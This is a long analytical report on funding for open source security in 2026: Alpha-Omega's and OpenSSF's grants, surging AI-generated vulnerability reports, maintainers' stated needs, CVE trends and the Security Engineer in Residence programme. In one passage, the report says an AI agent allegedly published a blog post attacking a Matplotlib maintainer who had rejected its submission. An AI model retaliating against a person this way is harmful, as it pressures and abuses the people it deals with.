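Security suffers first because a registry has to stay online before it can do anything else. Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* reports that registries identified more than 845,000 malicious packages between 2019 and early 2025. The median time to remove one was close to 39 hours, long enough for other software to include it.

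The obvious remedy is to charge for downloads, and Winser spends much of his time arguing against it. PyPI pays nothing for bandwidth because the network company Fastly donates it. If PyPI charged for downloads, companies would keep local copies, which is good practice anyway but leaves no income for security engineers. The other options have similar holes:

- A price per package fails because anyone may legally copy an open source package.
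- Subscribers would share accounts.
- Publishers who had to pay would set up registries of their own, probably less secure ones.
- Companies might pay for features such as control over their package names, but so far few have asked to.

He still thinks the sum required is modest. He reckons that if every company with more than $1 billion in revenue paid $10,000 a year, they would raise $100 million a year, or $10 million for each of ten large registries. That would take about 10,000 companies, and the $10 million is his own estimate of what a registry needs. By his estimate, grants can meet only a small part of the need. Alpha-Omega's $1.75 million in 2025 was less than 2% of the $100 million, and the whole March grant would fund all ten registries for about six and a half weeks.

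It is hard to get companies to pay for something they have always had for free. The case of Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, suggests that it may take a serious outage. The project was nearly abandoned, with a single maintainer, when makers of new AI coding tools came to rely on it. After a storage failure badly disrupted the service, Winser says, those companies realised that supporting it would cost them very little. Nobody wants a similar failure at PyPI. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* instead calls for commercial users to become paying customers, and a working group of registry leaders is discussing how. Winser wants the registries to act together, because users would leave the first one that charged alone.

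### OpenSSF's grants for technical projects

OpenSSF's own grants are much smaller and serve a different purpose. In 2025 its Technical Advisory Council, which oversees its technical work, awarded $663,248 to 14 proposals, an average of about $47,000. In 2024 it funded five proposals with $100,000.

Most of this money goes to tools and standards that OpenSSF's own groups develop. Six of the 14 awards concerned SLSA, a framework for showing how software was built and whether anyone tampered with it on the way. Others supported work on Sigstore, a system for signing software, including a website that monitors Sigstore's public log for anomalies. The council also paid for audits, technical writers, design work and a summer programme in which four people contributed to OpenSSF projects under a mentor.

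Such tools can help maintainers everywhere, but they have little to do with the triage help that OpenSSF promised in March. Its closest work in 2025 was in its working group on vulnerability disclosure, which discussed AI slop and planned to write guidance on it in 2026. OpenSSF had far less of a record of spending on triage than Alpha-Omega had of spending on engineers and audits.

### Joint drafting and loose agreements

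Alpha-Omega takes applications in quarterly cycles, which open in January, April, July and October. It said it moved to this system because review times had been unpredictable and money had been unevenly distributed. In the second month of each cycle, every applicant who has passed the first check writes the proposal and the statement of work with a member of Alpha-Omega's team. The proposal has to cover the project's licence, its importance and current security, the changes the grant should bring, how to measure them, and how soon the work can start.

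Joint drafting should help maintainers who know their code well but have never written a grant proposal. It also means Alpha-Omega judges proposals its own team helped to write. The question about starting dates reflects an early lesson. Winser wants money to go into work immediately, because a foundation may otherwise hold it unspent while looking for someone to plan the project.

The agreements contain few deadlines or fixed results. Alpha-Omega tells recipients that future funding depends on meaningful progress, and accepts that progress looks different from team to team. Winser tells grant recipients to "make us want to do this again". These loose terms spare engineers much paperwork and let them change plans when something urgent happens, such as the phishing attack on PyPI. But outsiders have no list of promised results to compare with what the recipient delivered.

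### How Alpha-Omega judges its results

When asked on the OpenSSF podcast whether Alpha-Omega was turning money into security, Winser said that it measures its work "anecdotally right now". He admitted that this was not ideal but thought it was good enough for now. He said that a billion-dollar fund would face stronger demands for measurement, and that anyone who tries to measure developers' productivity is on "a very dangerous road".

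He has a point about productivity, since an engineer paid by the number of fixes could easily produce many trivial ones. But Alpha-Omega could measure outcomes for users without ranking engineers, for example by tracking how long serious flaws stay open.

Winser's main evidence is the monthly reports in Alpha-Omega's public repository. He says they document security work that would not otherwise have happened, and that other work tends to follow. The first claim is convincing for the salaried posts, since nobody else was paying for them. The second is harder to check. Security became more pressing everywhere after 2022, and without a comparison with similar projects that received no grant, nobody can tell how much of the later work the grants caused.

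The recipients who write the reports also hope for another grant, and Alpha-Omega has asked them to tell good stories, but they are still fairly candid. Ruby Central wrote in 2025 that few people were taking part in its new security working group. Some reports also contain figures that a proper evaluation would need. Someone reported a vulnerability in Open VSX on 4 May 2025, and the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, deployed the fix on 24 June, 51 days later. Collecting such intervals from all recipients, before and after a grant, would show whether repairs were getting faster. Alpha-Omega made faster repair part of its test for the March grant, but its quarterly reports include only scattered cases.

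The summary figures also need care. In March 2026 OpenSSF cited "52 vulnerabilities fixed" as a result of the 2025 security work, but the detailed section of its annual report describes the same 52 as "issues, findings, or hardening recommendations addressed". A hardening recommendation is advice on making software harder to attack, and it need not involve a vulnerability. The report's opening pages also list more than 60 audits and engagements as completed, while a later page describes over 60 projects as still "undergoing assessment and remediation work". The same work produced six new or updated threat models, which is a small number for 60 projects, given Winser's own complaint about missing threat models.

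## What maintainers said they needed in March 2026

The Linux Foundation's press release of 17 March quoted one maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel and belongs to its security team. He said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem that AI tools were causing for open source security teams. He also endorsed OpenSSF, one of the grant's two managers, saying it had the resources to support many projects that would help overworked maintainers with triage. Alpha-Omega left the need he named, help with incoming reports, out of its three objectives.

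### Kroah-Hartman's interviews

He was more specific with reporters over the next ten days. In IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026), published on 23 March, he said the core Linux team could handle its own reports. He thought the help should go to the 500 most used open source projects, which usually have one to five developers each. They could use it for triage and for assigning CVEs, which takes a lot of time. He also imagined the grant paying for bug-fixing tools that developers run locally.

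His 500 projects are a twentieth of Alpha-Omega's target of 10,000. Splitting the $12.5 million equally among the 500 would give each project $25,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay for about ten hours of work a week for a year, which would be a real help to a project with two developers.

Kroah-Hartman also appeared with OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson on theCUBE (2026), a video programme broadcasting from KubeCon in Amsterdam. He said that the kernel team used to receive AI reports that were obviously worthless, but that something had "switched a month ago" and the reports were now real. Maintainers of other core projects had told him the same. He called most of the flaws small and easy to find. A model looks at a bug that someone has already fixed and searches for the same pattern elsewhere. The kernel has enough people to share the resulting work, but he said the new funding would help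 maintainers of much smaller projects get the tools to manage it.

As an example of a useful tool, he described a system that Google built and donated to the Linux Foundation. It reviews proposed changes on the kernel's public mailing list before maintainers accept them. The March announcements focused mostly on two other jobs, sorting reports from strangers and searching old code.

On 26 March The Register published another interview with him. According to PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*, he told The Register that he had given a model "a really stupid prompt" and received 60 problems with a fix for each. About two-thirds of the fixes were right, and the rest were wrong but still pointed to a fairly real problem.

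He gave a much worse figure at KubeCon. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026) reported his example of 30 vulnerabilities flagged by a frontier model, of which only four were legitimate. The others were redundant, would have broken something else, or relied on outdated training data. The two examples probably measured different things, since a real bug with a correct fix is not necessarily a new vulnerability. Neither article named the model or the code. In both cases, an experienced maintainer had to separate the good results from the bad, which takes time that small projects lack.

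### Other maintainers

Few other maintainers spoke for themselves that month. James Ranson, who maintains Trickster, told Axios for a 10 March article that he and others were "all just praying" not to become the next target. Axios reported that the poor reports were then going mainly to the most popular projects, so Ranson was expressing a fear of future reports more than describing his current workload. The same article quoted Daniel Stenberg of curl, who had written that the endless submissions took "a serious mental toll" and sapped his team's will to live.

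Axios also reported on Scott Shambaugh, who maintains Matplotlib, a Python tool for drawing charts. In February he rejected an AI agent's submission because the project did not accept submissions from agents. The agent then allegedly published a blog post accusing him of ego and insecurity, and an apology the next day. Shambaugh did not say in the article what help he wanted, but his case suggests that projects need a way to refuse automated submissions without leaving one volunteer to take the abuse.

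On 17 March, GitHub quoted Christian Grobmeier, who maintains the Log4j library, as saying that "our AI has to be better than the attacking AI". GitHub presented this as a reason to help maintainers with triage and fixes as well as with finding flaws. But on its own, the sentence is about how strong the defenders' tools are, so it fits Alpha-Omega's promise of early access better than triage.

The best figures came from Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the network software HAProxy and a member of the kernel's security list. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April, Tarreau wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year that had risen to about ten a week, and the whole increase was slop. Since January 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. The team had to bring in more maintainers.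 It was also seeing the same bug reported by two people using slightly different tools, which was new and now happened every day.

The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after Node.js and other JavaScript projects, spoke for many maintainers in its appeal *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up*. The appeal is undated, but its latest figures are from January 2026. Node.js usually received six or seven security reports a month. Between 15 December and 15 January it received over 30, compared with three in the same period a year before.

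The foundation asked reporters to confirm that a flaw exists, judge it against the project's threat model, and explain its impact and how to reproduce it. It asked companies for money and engineers' time, and said paying people to handle reports, fixes and releases had made an immediate difference at its projects. Node.js had also started requiring a minimum reputation score from anyone reporting through HackerOne, and offered a chat channel to people whose scores were too low.

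### Officials speaking about maintainers

Robinson was the most prominent official to describe maintainers' needs in March. He does not maintain one of the overwhelmed projects, and his organisation is one of the two managing the grant. At KubeCon he repeated his estimate of two to eight hours per report and warned against simply turning reports away. In Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point* (2026), he predicted that if a project rejected researchers or agents, they would go public and damage its reputation.

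On theCUBE he gave the clearest account that month of how OpenSSF might use the grant. He described a programme that OpenSSF was "thinking about putting together", which would give developers token credits (prepaid use of AI models) and bring in people to help integrate the tools. The programme might also include a tool that compares similar submissions and recommends the best, leaving the decision to the maintainer.

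Robinson feared the effects of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers responsible for handling vulnerabilities in their products. From 11 September 2026 they must report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or face heavy fines. Robinson imagined a thousand companies using AI to write slightly different patches for the same bug and sending them all to one maintainer. "I would love to have that problem," said Kroah-Hartman, who was sitting next to him. He was less sure about the tool that would pick the best patch, and said, "Maybe. I'd love to see that."

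The difference may come from their positions. Robinson has to plan for projects with one volunteer, whom a thousand patches would overwhelm. The kernel has people who can choose among patches, and for them a rough patch is a better starting point than none. Kroah-Hartman also said he would like to know who uses the kernel and what problems they have, because open source developers usually have no way to find out.

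Mark Ryland is a security director at AWS, one of the grant's donors. In ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*, he said that many projects had written rules for AI submissions and that others had stopped accepting outside contributions.

### A small and closely connected group

Only five named maintainers described the problem or a need in their own words: Kroah-Hartman, Stenberg, Ranson, Grobmeier and Tarreau. Kroah-Hartman, who said the most, is a fellow of the Linux Foundation, which lists both Linux and Node.js among its projects. The CNCF is also part of the Linux Foundation. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026), a write-up of the joint interview published on 27 March, disclosed that the CNCF had sponsored the segment but had no editorial control. The OpenJS Foundation receives money from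 Alpha-Omega.

Stenberg and Grobmeier work on projects outside the foundation, but Stenberg's words came from his earlier writing, and one of the donors picked the single sentence from Grobmeier. The volume of press coverage adds little evidence of what maintainers needed. OpenSSF's March newsletter lists more than two dozen outlets that wrote about its work, including Diginomica, whose headline described maintainers as "drowning in AI-generated security noise". Some of these articles, such as ITPro's, reused Kroah-Hartman's statement from the press release.

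These ties don't make the complaints doubtful. Tarreau and Stenberg had no evident reason to exaggerate how many reports they received, and Kroah-Hartman argued against his own team's interest when he said it could cope. The larger weakness is that only Ranson in this group spoke from a smaller project, although most open source projects with a known number of maintainers have only one. Most of the claims about what such maintainers need are therefore assumptions made by a kernel developer and an OpenSSF official.

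### From poor reports to valid ones

Kroah-Hartman's "month ago" points to late February 2026 for the improvement in reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Robinson linked it to Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview and similar programmes from OpenAI. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, after the kernel team had noticed the change, so its launch cannot have started it. Kroah-Hartman told The Register that he did not know the cause, but that either the tools had improved or more people had begun to use them.

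The improvement extended beyond the kernel. On the day of the Register interview, Kroah-Hartman wrote that it was real, in a discussion started by hanno (2026) on a social network for kernel developers. Someone from curl replied that curl was also getting many accurate reports made with AI.

Better reports are good for users, but they change the kind of help maintainers need. By Tarreau's numbers, when the kernel's security list received ten reports a week and the increase was all slop, a perfect filter would have brought the total back to two or three. At five to ten reports each working day, the list receives 25 to 50 a week. If most are correct, that filter would still leave at least 13 a week, more than the list received in total each week the year before. Removing duplicates would lower that number, but someone still has to understand each distinct flaw, fix it and get the fix to users.

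A filter can also become less useful to a project as the reports improve. It saves the most time when nearly all of them are wrong. Once most are right, the main shortage is of people who know the code well enough to approve a fix. OpenSSF's promise of help with triage suited the winter's reports, but by the time of the announcement, the kernel and some other large projects already needed more help with repairs.

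How long maintainers will need help depends on whether people are reporting bugs faster than developers are writing them. Tarreau suspected they were, in which case the projects were working through a backlog that would eventually shrink. A one-off grant suits a temporary surge in reports much better than a permanent increase. In *Significant raise of reports*, the reader rgmoore (2026) replied to him on the Linux news site LWN on 31 March that projects could count on the backlog shrinking only if they examined new code just as closely before accepting it. The kernel's review system, which PC Gamer identified as Sashiko, is an attempt to do that. According to rgmoore, the kernel developer Andrew Morton was trying to require it for changes to memory management.

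### What a useful report contains

Maintainers put their wishes for better reports most exactly in May. Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, proposed new instructions for people who report kernel bugs with the help of AI, and Kroah-Hartman approved them. Tarreau asked for five things:

- **Length.** The report should be short and begin with the affected files, the versions and the impact, so that nobody has to search several pages for them.
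- **Format.** It should be plain text, because formatting marks get in the way when maintainers forward or quote it.
- **Impact.** It should stick to what the reporter can verify, such as a specific privilege that any user could gain. Many AI reports ignore the kernel's threat model and invent theoretical consequences.
- **Reproducer.** It should include a program that triggers the bug, and the reporter must have tested it. If the tool cannot produce one, the reporter should seriously doubt the finding.
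- **Fix.** It should propose a repair that the reporter has also tested. Tarreau observed that many AI tools are better at writing code than at judging it.

He warned that maintainers might ignore reports that fell short, and asked people to consider whether anyone is affected. If a file has a single maintainer and nobody has changed it for over a year, it is probably for very old hardware with almost no users left, and a report is not worth the maintainer's time. That rule of thumb makes sense for kernel drivers, but it would be dangerous elsewhere. Many small libraries have one maintainer and rarely change because they are finished, and other software still depends on them.

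All five requests move work from the maintainer to the reporter. They require almost nothing from a project, and a reporter with a capable model can meet most of them quickly. They don't help with people who never read the instructions, although Tarreau suggested having the AI tool read them too. It is unclear how much time good formatting saves. Techzine reported that maintainers can process a properly formatted report "in hours", compared with two to eight hours for an unstructured one, and those ranges may overlap.

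### The needs beside the plan

The needs that maintainers and the OpenJS Foundation stated match the March plan unevenly:

| Need | Who stated it | Closest part of the March plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer unchecked reports | Stenberg, OpenJS Foundation | OpenSSF's promised help with triage |
| Verified impact and steps to reproduce the flaw | OpenJS Foundation, Tarreau (May) | None |
| A tested fix with each report | Tarreau (May) | None for outside reports; Alpha-Omega's AI tools are to help fix what projects find |
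| Fewer duplicates | Tarreau | Robinson's idea of a tool that compares submissions |
| Help with triage and CVEs at small, heavily used projects | Kroah-Hartman | OpenSSF's promised help with triage; CVE work not mentioned |
| Paid security roles | OpenJS Foundation | Alpha-Omega's existing staff grants; no number of new posts in March |
| Fixing tools that run locally | Kroah-Hartman | Tools and training, but no promise that they would run locally |
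| AI at least as good as the attackers' | Grobmeier | Alpha-Omega's early access for 10,000 projects |
| Knowing who uses the software | Kroah-Hartman | None |

Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF could not have met all of these needs with money. Only reporters can check their findings before they send them, and the March plan included no requests or requirements for reporters. An OpenSSF working group was drafting a guide to AI slop that month, but it is for the maintainers who receive the reports.

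The tools in the plan come closest to what a maintainer requested, but still differ from it. Kroah-Hartman wanted tools that run locally, while Robinson spoke of token credits, which pay for models that usually run on a company's servers. A developer who runs a tool on their own machine does not have to send an unpublished flaw to an outside company, and can keep using the tool after the credits run out. But the strongest models were available only through their makers, so a project that insisted on local tools would have had to accept weaker ones. A maintainer who wants to outmatch attackers, as Grobmeier did, will instead want the best model available, wherever it runs.

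Nobody promised maintainers regular pay in the March plan. Winser had already argued that volunteers with no spare time could not do much more work for money. That is true of people whose day jobs fill the week, but steady pay might let some of them cut back on those jobs. Many maintainers would still appreciate consistent financial support, according to Google's *Community feedback* (2026), a 30 June post about a session at an open meetup for GitHub Maintainer Month.

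### Duplicates and volume after March

Less than two months after Kroah-Hartman said the kernel could cope, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 17 May that the continued flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reproduced his message, in which he blamed enormous duplication from different people running the same tools on the same code and finding the same bugs.

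Torvalds also had a remedy that costs nothing, which was to handle duplicate AI-generated reports in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, he called the private handling of such reports "a waste of time for everybody involved" and pointed to new documentation on how to deal with them. Reporters on a private list cannot see that someone else has already sent in the same bug. Attackers can read public reports too, although a bug that several people have found with ordinary tools is no longer much of a secret.

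OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, had a similar experience. Its team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it now received roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. The count includes questions, so not all 70 claimed a vulnerability. An advisory from OpenSSL (2026) that month gives an example of duplicate reports, in which three people reported the same flaw, on 27 July, 1 August and 16 August, and one developer wrote the fix.

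Duplicates account for only part of the growth. Robinson, who also became chief technology officer of the Akrites repair effort, estimated that about 30% of the thousands of reports it had received were duplicates. If the share were the same at OpenSSL, removing them would cut 70 messages a month to 49, still more than five times the old level. Robinson had worried in March about too many patches, but by September he was saying that "just finding the problem is not useful". Akrites now requires anyone who wants its help with a finding to submit a patch as well.

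Some vulnerabilities are in projects that no one maintains. Robinson estimated that between 16% and 40% of open source projects have been abandoned or retired but are still in use. Other vulnerabilities are reported to companies before they are reported to the project. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open source software, runs a coalition called Athena whose members pool the flaws they find with advanced models. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said in early July that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high. Chainguard first fixes them privately for members, and the coalition then discloses them to the projects. Maintainers may therefore have many more findings coming than they have received so far.

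The poor reports have not disappeared either. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reported in October on a Linux Foundation survey, which found that slop hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now ranked burnout as their top concern. Large projects thus need both a filter for the bad reports and people to fix the problems that good ones reveal. Some companies had begun to combine the two by then. In November, Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, described a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

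### The CVE count

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities also grew quickly in 2026. The security company SOCRadar counted 6,236 new CVEs in March and 10,536 in August, up 56% and 190% from the same months in 2025 (*CVE trends*, 2026). Poleg found 9,919 in the US National Vulnerability Database for July, up from 3,933 a year earlier. SOCRadar counted 9,761 for July 2026.

The Stack's *CVEs in 2025 analysis* gives a record total of 48,185 CVEs for 2025. SOCRadar's figures for March to August 2026 add up to 47,236, nearly as many in six months.

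AI explains at most part of the rise in CVEs. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, 46% more than he had forecast, and attributed most of the excess to two organisations that assign CVE numbers. One was GitHub, which assigned 785 CVEs in those months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. It had enlarged its team and was deliberately assigning CVEs to old advisories that lacked them. By SOCRadar's figures, the total for January to April 2025 was about 16,000, so GitHub's extra 3,528 account for most of the growth in early 2026.

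That explanation fits the spring better than the summer, when the monthly total rose by several thousand more. No comparable breakdown shows how much of the later rise came from AI, from GitHub or from other changes in record-keeping. Poleg warns that the counts measure reporting, so they can rise because more people search for flaws or because reporting habits change. CVE counts also leave out the invalid reports that maintainers had to read, so they can miss much of the maintainers' work.

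The Linux kernel shows how the rules for assigning CVEs affect the counts. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Linux began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and has since given them to thousands of ordinary bug fixes. The vulnerability-management company Mondoo counted 5,803 kernel CVEs in 2025, according to IT Brew, but found that attackers had exploited only one. A forum post, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, reports an average of around 500 per kernel release before version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. Many of the flaws are in old or obscure drivers, where they do little harm. The post also cites the large number of reports as one reason kernel developers have been deleting obsolete code this year rather than repairing it.

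## Security engineers placed in open source ecosystems

The OpenJS Foundation had appealed for money to pay people who handle reports, fixes and releases. In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began funding such people in several ecosystems under the title Security Engineer in Residence (SEIR). This is the largest visible programme since the March announcement, with 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, according to its own page, Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. It started with six-month engagements, and Alpha-Omega has since renewed it for another six months.

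An organisation within the ecosystem, such as the Rust Foundation or Ruby Central, contracts the engineers and pays them with an Alpha-Omega grant. Earlier staff grants, such as Seth Larson's at the Python Software Foundation, worked in much the same way. The new posts are shorter and deal mainly with AI's effect on security reports.

### What the engineers do

Alpha-Omega divides the role into six parts:

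1. The engineers look for flaws in the ecosystem's projects, by hand and with AI, and confirm each one before they tell a maintainer.
2. They explain the finding, judge how severe it is in context, help to write the fix and coordinate disclosure and release.
3. They step in when something urgent happens, including a sudden wave of reports.
4. They earn maintainers' trust by giving advice that maintainers can use.
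5. They write down their methods and build tools, prompts and threat models, so that the work does not depend on one person.
6. They meet their counterparts in other ecosystems and share what they have learned.

The role therefore includes both of the jobs that the March announcements described, sorting reports from strangers and searching code for new flaws.

Unlike an auditor, a SEIR stays while the maintainers repair flaws and also handles incoming reports. Alpha-Omega says the role is "not an audit or enforcement function". The Eclipse Foundation told its projects that maintainers would keep ownership of their code. The engineers can propose a fix, but the maintainer decides whether to accept it.

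Ruby Central has published the most detailed account of how this works, in *Security Engineers in Residence*. Its team ranks gems, as Ruby packages are known, by a formula:

Priority = Criticality × (1 − Risk) × Maintenance

Criticality runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much other software depends on the gem. Risk also runs from 0 to 1, but 1 means safe, so subtracting the score from 1 gives more dangerous gems a higher priority. Maintenance ranges from 0.925 for a healthy gem to 1.25 for an abandoned one.

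Two gems that both have a criticality of 0.8 can have very different priorities. If one is abandoned and has a risk number of 0.2, its priority is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.80. If the other is healthy and has a risk number of 0.9, its priority is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.925 = 0.074. Most of that gap comes from the risk number. Abandonment can raise a gem's priority by at most 35% over that of a healthy one, so an abandoned gem that few people use stays near the bottom of the list.

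When a scan finds a possible flaw, a person has to confirm it and decide whether it is worth the maintainer's time. The team then contacts the maintainer privately with instructions for reproducing the flaw and, where possible, a suggested fix. It asks for an acknowledgement within about two weeks and treats 90 days as a flexible upper limit for disclosure. If a maintainer never responds about a serious flaw, Ruby Central's staff can decide together to publish it as a last resort.

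In its first report, the team described a flaw in Nokogiri, a library for reading HTML and XML, that could let a specially written input hang a server. The maintainers confirmed and fixed it. Such reports include most of what Tarreau asked for in May, but maintainers still have to review and release each fix.

### Eleven ecosystems and 26 engineers

Ten of the 11 "ecosystems" are Rust, PHP, JavaScript and Node.js, Ruby, Perl, Erlang and Elixir, Drupal, Eclipse, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. The other is the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security audits. In *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)*, Helen Woeste of OSTIF described its contribution as a team of six full-time researchers who go where help is scarce. When she wrote, they were working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues.

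Rust's team is one full-time engineer, Jacob Finkelman, who has worked on the language's package manager since 2018. The Eclipse Foundation split its funding between two people. Alessia Nardotto handles incoming reports and incidents, while Miruna Sandor builds AI tools to find and sort flaws and compares the tools with established scanners.

Drupal, a system for building websites, divided its grant among several part-time people because its rules bar engineers from approving their own fixes. Tiffany Farriss of the Drupal Association wrote in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that one full-time engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them. The grant therefore pays one person to write fixes, two to review them and one to look after Drupal's own website and update system. Two more coordinate the work.

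The figure of 26 engineers is hard to reconcile with the teams that recipients describe. Ruby and Perl have seven people each, OSTIF has six, Drupal has at least four, PHP and Eclipse have two each, and Rust and Node.js have one each. That makes at least 30, without counting anyone in Erlang, FreeBSD or the kernel. Alpha-Omega's count must leave out some of them, perhaps coordinators or people who give only a few hours. In *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation*, written after a United Nations event in the summer, Alpha-Omega's Mirko Swillus mentioned 30 paid experts. Neither figure is a count of full-time posts, and with so many people working part-time, the full-time equivalent is probably well below 26.

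### How they share methods

Engineers in different ecosystems form what Alpha-Omega calls a virtual team, which meets regularly. Farriss says that through this team, for example, Drupal began using a procedure OSTIF had written to separate real findings from noise in incoming reports. The team at Drupal, which is written in PHP, has also worked closely with Volker Dusch, who leads the PHP effort.

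Ulises Gascón, the Node.js engineer, has built more than 16 sets of instructions for AI models for handling security reports, from the first acknowledgement to the public announcement. Kylie Wagar-Dirks wrote in *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence* that Gascón would publish them so that engineers elsewhere could adapt them. He also planned to write standard answers for recurring types of report.

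Alpha-Omega also offers a shared scanner, Scrutineer, which uses publicly available AI models. Yesenia Yser, a security manager at Microsoft, reported in *Join the Fight* that roughly half of the code repositories examined with such tools had flaws that needed triage and repair. She didn't say how many repositories were examined or how they were chosen.

Other ecosystems can probably reuse a procedure for checking reports, since a report that cites a nonexistent function is easy to spot in any language. Severity judgements are harder to reuse. Ruby Central, for instance, rates flaws by how people deploy Ruby programs in practice, which is of little use to someone who works on an operating system.

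### The activity figures

Alpha-Omega gives four figures for what the engineers do in six months:

| Activity | Projection for six months | Average per two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Project engagements | about 2,500 | 190 |
| Findings validated, triaged or remediated | about 7,300 | 560 |
| Support requests from maintainers | about 380 | 29 |
| Guides, advisories and reusable workflows | about 570 | 44 |

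These figures are projections. Engineers reported their own work in surveys that each covered two weeks, and Alpha-Omega states on the page that it scaled the answers up to six months. The last column converts the figures back to two weeks by dividing by 13, the number of two-week periods in six months. Alpha-Omega does not give the number of surveys or the share of engineers who answered.

Scaling up to six months magnifies anything unusual about the weeks surveyed. If a burst of reports added 100 findings to one of two surveys, the average would rise by 50 and the six-month projection by 650. A fortnight with 100 fewer findings than usual would lower the projection by the same amount.

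Findings take up far more of the list than anything else. Maintainers across all 11 ecosystems ask for help about 15 times a week, which is low for communities of this size. They may not know about the engineers yet, or the engineers may contact them before they ask.

The total of 7,300 findings is plausible only if the engineers closed most of them quickly. At Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report, checking them all would take 14,600 to 58,400 hours. Twenty-six people working forty hours a week for six months would have about 27,000 hours, or 3.7 hours per finding, which would also have to cover fixes, guides and meetings. Many of the engineers are part-time, so the actual hours available would be fewer.

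This is possible because the category is broad. A report that an engineer dismisses as a duplicate in five minutes counts the same as a flaw that takes a week to repair. A finding might count twice if an engineer confirmed it during one survey and fixed it during the next. Many of the findings are not vulnerabilities. In *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026), the PHP Foundation noted that its team works on issues outside PHP's definition of a vulnerability that are still worth fixing.

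The 7,300 figure doesn't show how many flaws the engineers fixed. It also combines outside reports, where an engineer's help saves maintainers time, with newly found flaws, which add to their work. Without separate counts, it is impossible to tell how much time maintainers saved.

The 2,500 engagements are equally hard to compare with Alpha-Omega's target of 10,000 projects, because an engineer who helps one project five times may well report five engagements. The engagements would cover a quarter of the target in six months only if each were with a different project.

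Some of the work had already begun, which makes it even harder to know what would have happened without the programme. Wagar-Dirks wrote that Gascón was "already doing most of this work" when the grant arrived. In April, Erlang's security staff began using AI to find flaws, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026). Farriss says the grant partly pays Drupal's two reviewers for work they would otherwise do as volunteers.

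Paying volunteers can still be useful, because they may do more work or continue for longer, and Gascón expected to help many projects besides his own. But the survey counts all of an engineer's work, while the programme contributed only the part that would not have been done without it.

Some recipients themselves distrust such totals. The Eclipse Foundation wants to judge its engineers by trust, accuracy and reduced risk, never by "vulnerability counts for their own sake". In *Strengthening Security for the Ruby Ecosystem*, Ruby Central likewise wrote that the funding did not buy "a number that looks good in a report". Their caution is reasonable because an engineer under pressure to raise a count could send maintainers more findings than they can use. Neither organisation explained how it would measure trust or reduced risk.

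### Whether the March 2026 grant pays for the engineers

The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* states that part of the $12.5 million announced in March 2026 pays for Finkelman's position, but does not say how much.

Other recipients are less clear about the source of their funding. The Eclipse Foundation introduced its award by recalling that Alpha-Omega had announced new grant funding "earlier this year". This very likely means the March grant, but the foundation did not state the donors, the total, or the amount of its own award. The PHP Foundation (2026) described the March grant and then its own award, without saying that the grant paid for the award. It called Drupal's award similar, and the Rust Foundation described the PHP and Drupal grants as parallel to its own. All four awards probably come from the March grant.

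It is less clear whether Perl's funding came from the March grant. CPANSec, the volunteer group that handles security for Perl's package registry, received $250,000 through the programme. Its *Announcing the April Task Force* (2026) links the money to a September 2025 open letter about the cost of running package registries and does not mention the March grant. The open letter may explain why Perl qualified for support, but the March donors could still have supplied the money. The sentence CPANSec quotes from its grant letter is about how critical Perl is and does not identify the source of the money. Ruby Central and Wagar-Dirks mention only a grant from Alpha-Omega.

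FOSS Force's *FreeBSD Launches AI-Assisted Project to Find and Fix Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported the one other public amount: FreeBSD, an open source operating system, also got $250,000, for a six-month project. If all 11 recipients had received that much, the first six months would have cost $2.75 million, and a renewal on the same terms would bring the total to $5.5 million, or 44% of the March grant. The true sum could be quite different. Yser suggested that about $50,000 might pay for an engineer in a smaller community such as Erlang's, while OSTIF has six full-time researchers to pay.

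Contracts might be found in Alpha-Omega's public repository, where recipients post their monthly reports. A February 2026 copy of the repository's front page lists Alpha-Omega's work with the Eclipse and FreeBSD foundations as active and links it to folders for 2024. This shows that Alpha-Omega was funding both foundations before the March grant, but the copy predates the SEIR programme, so it doesn't show who pays for the new posts.

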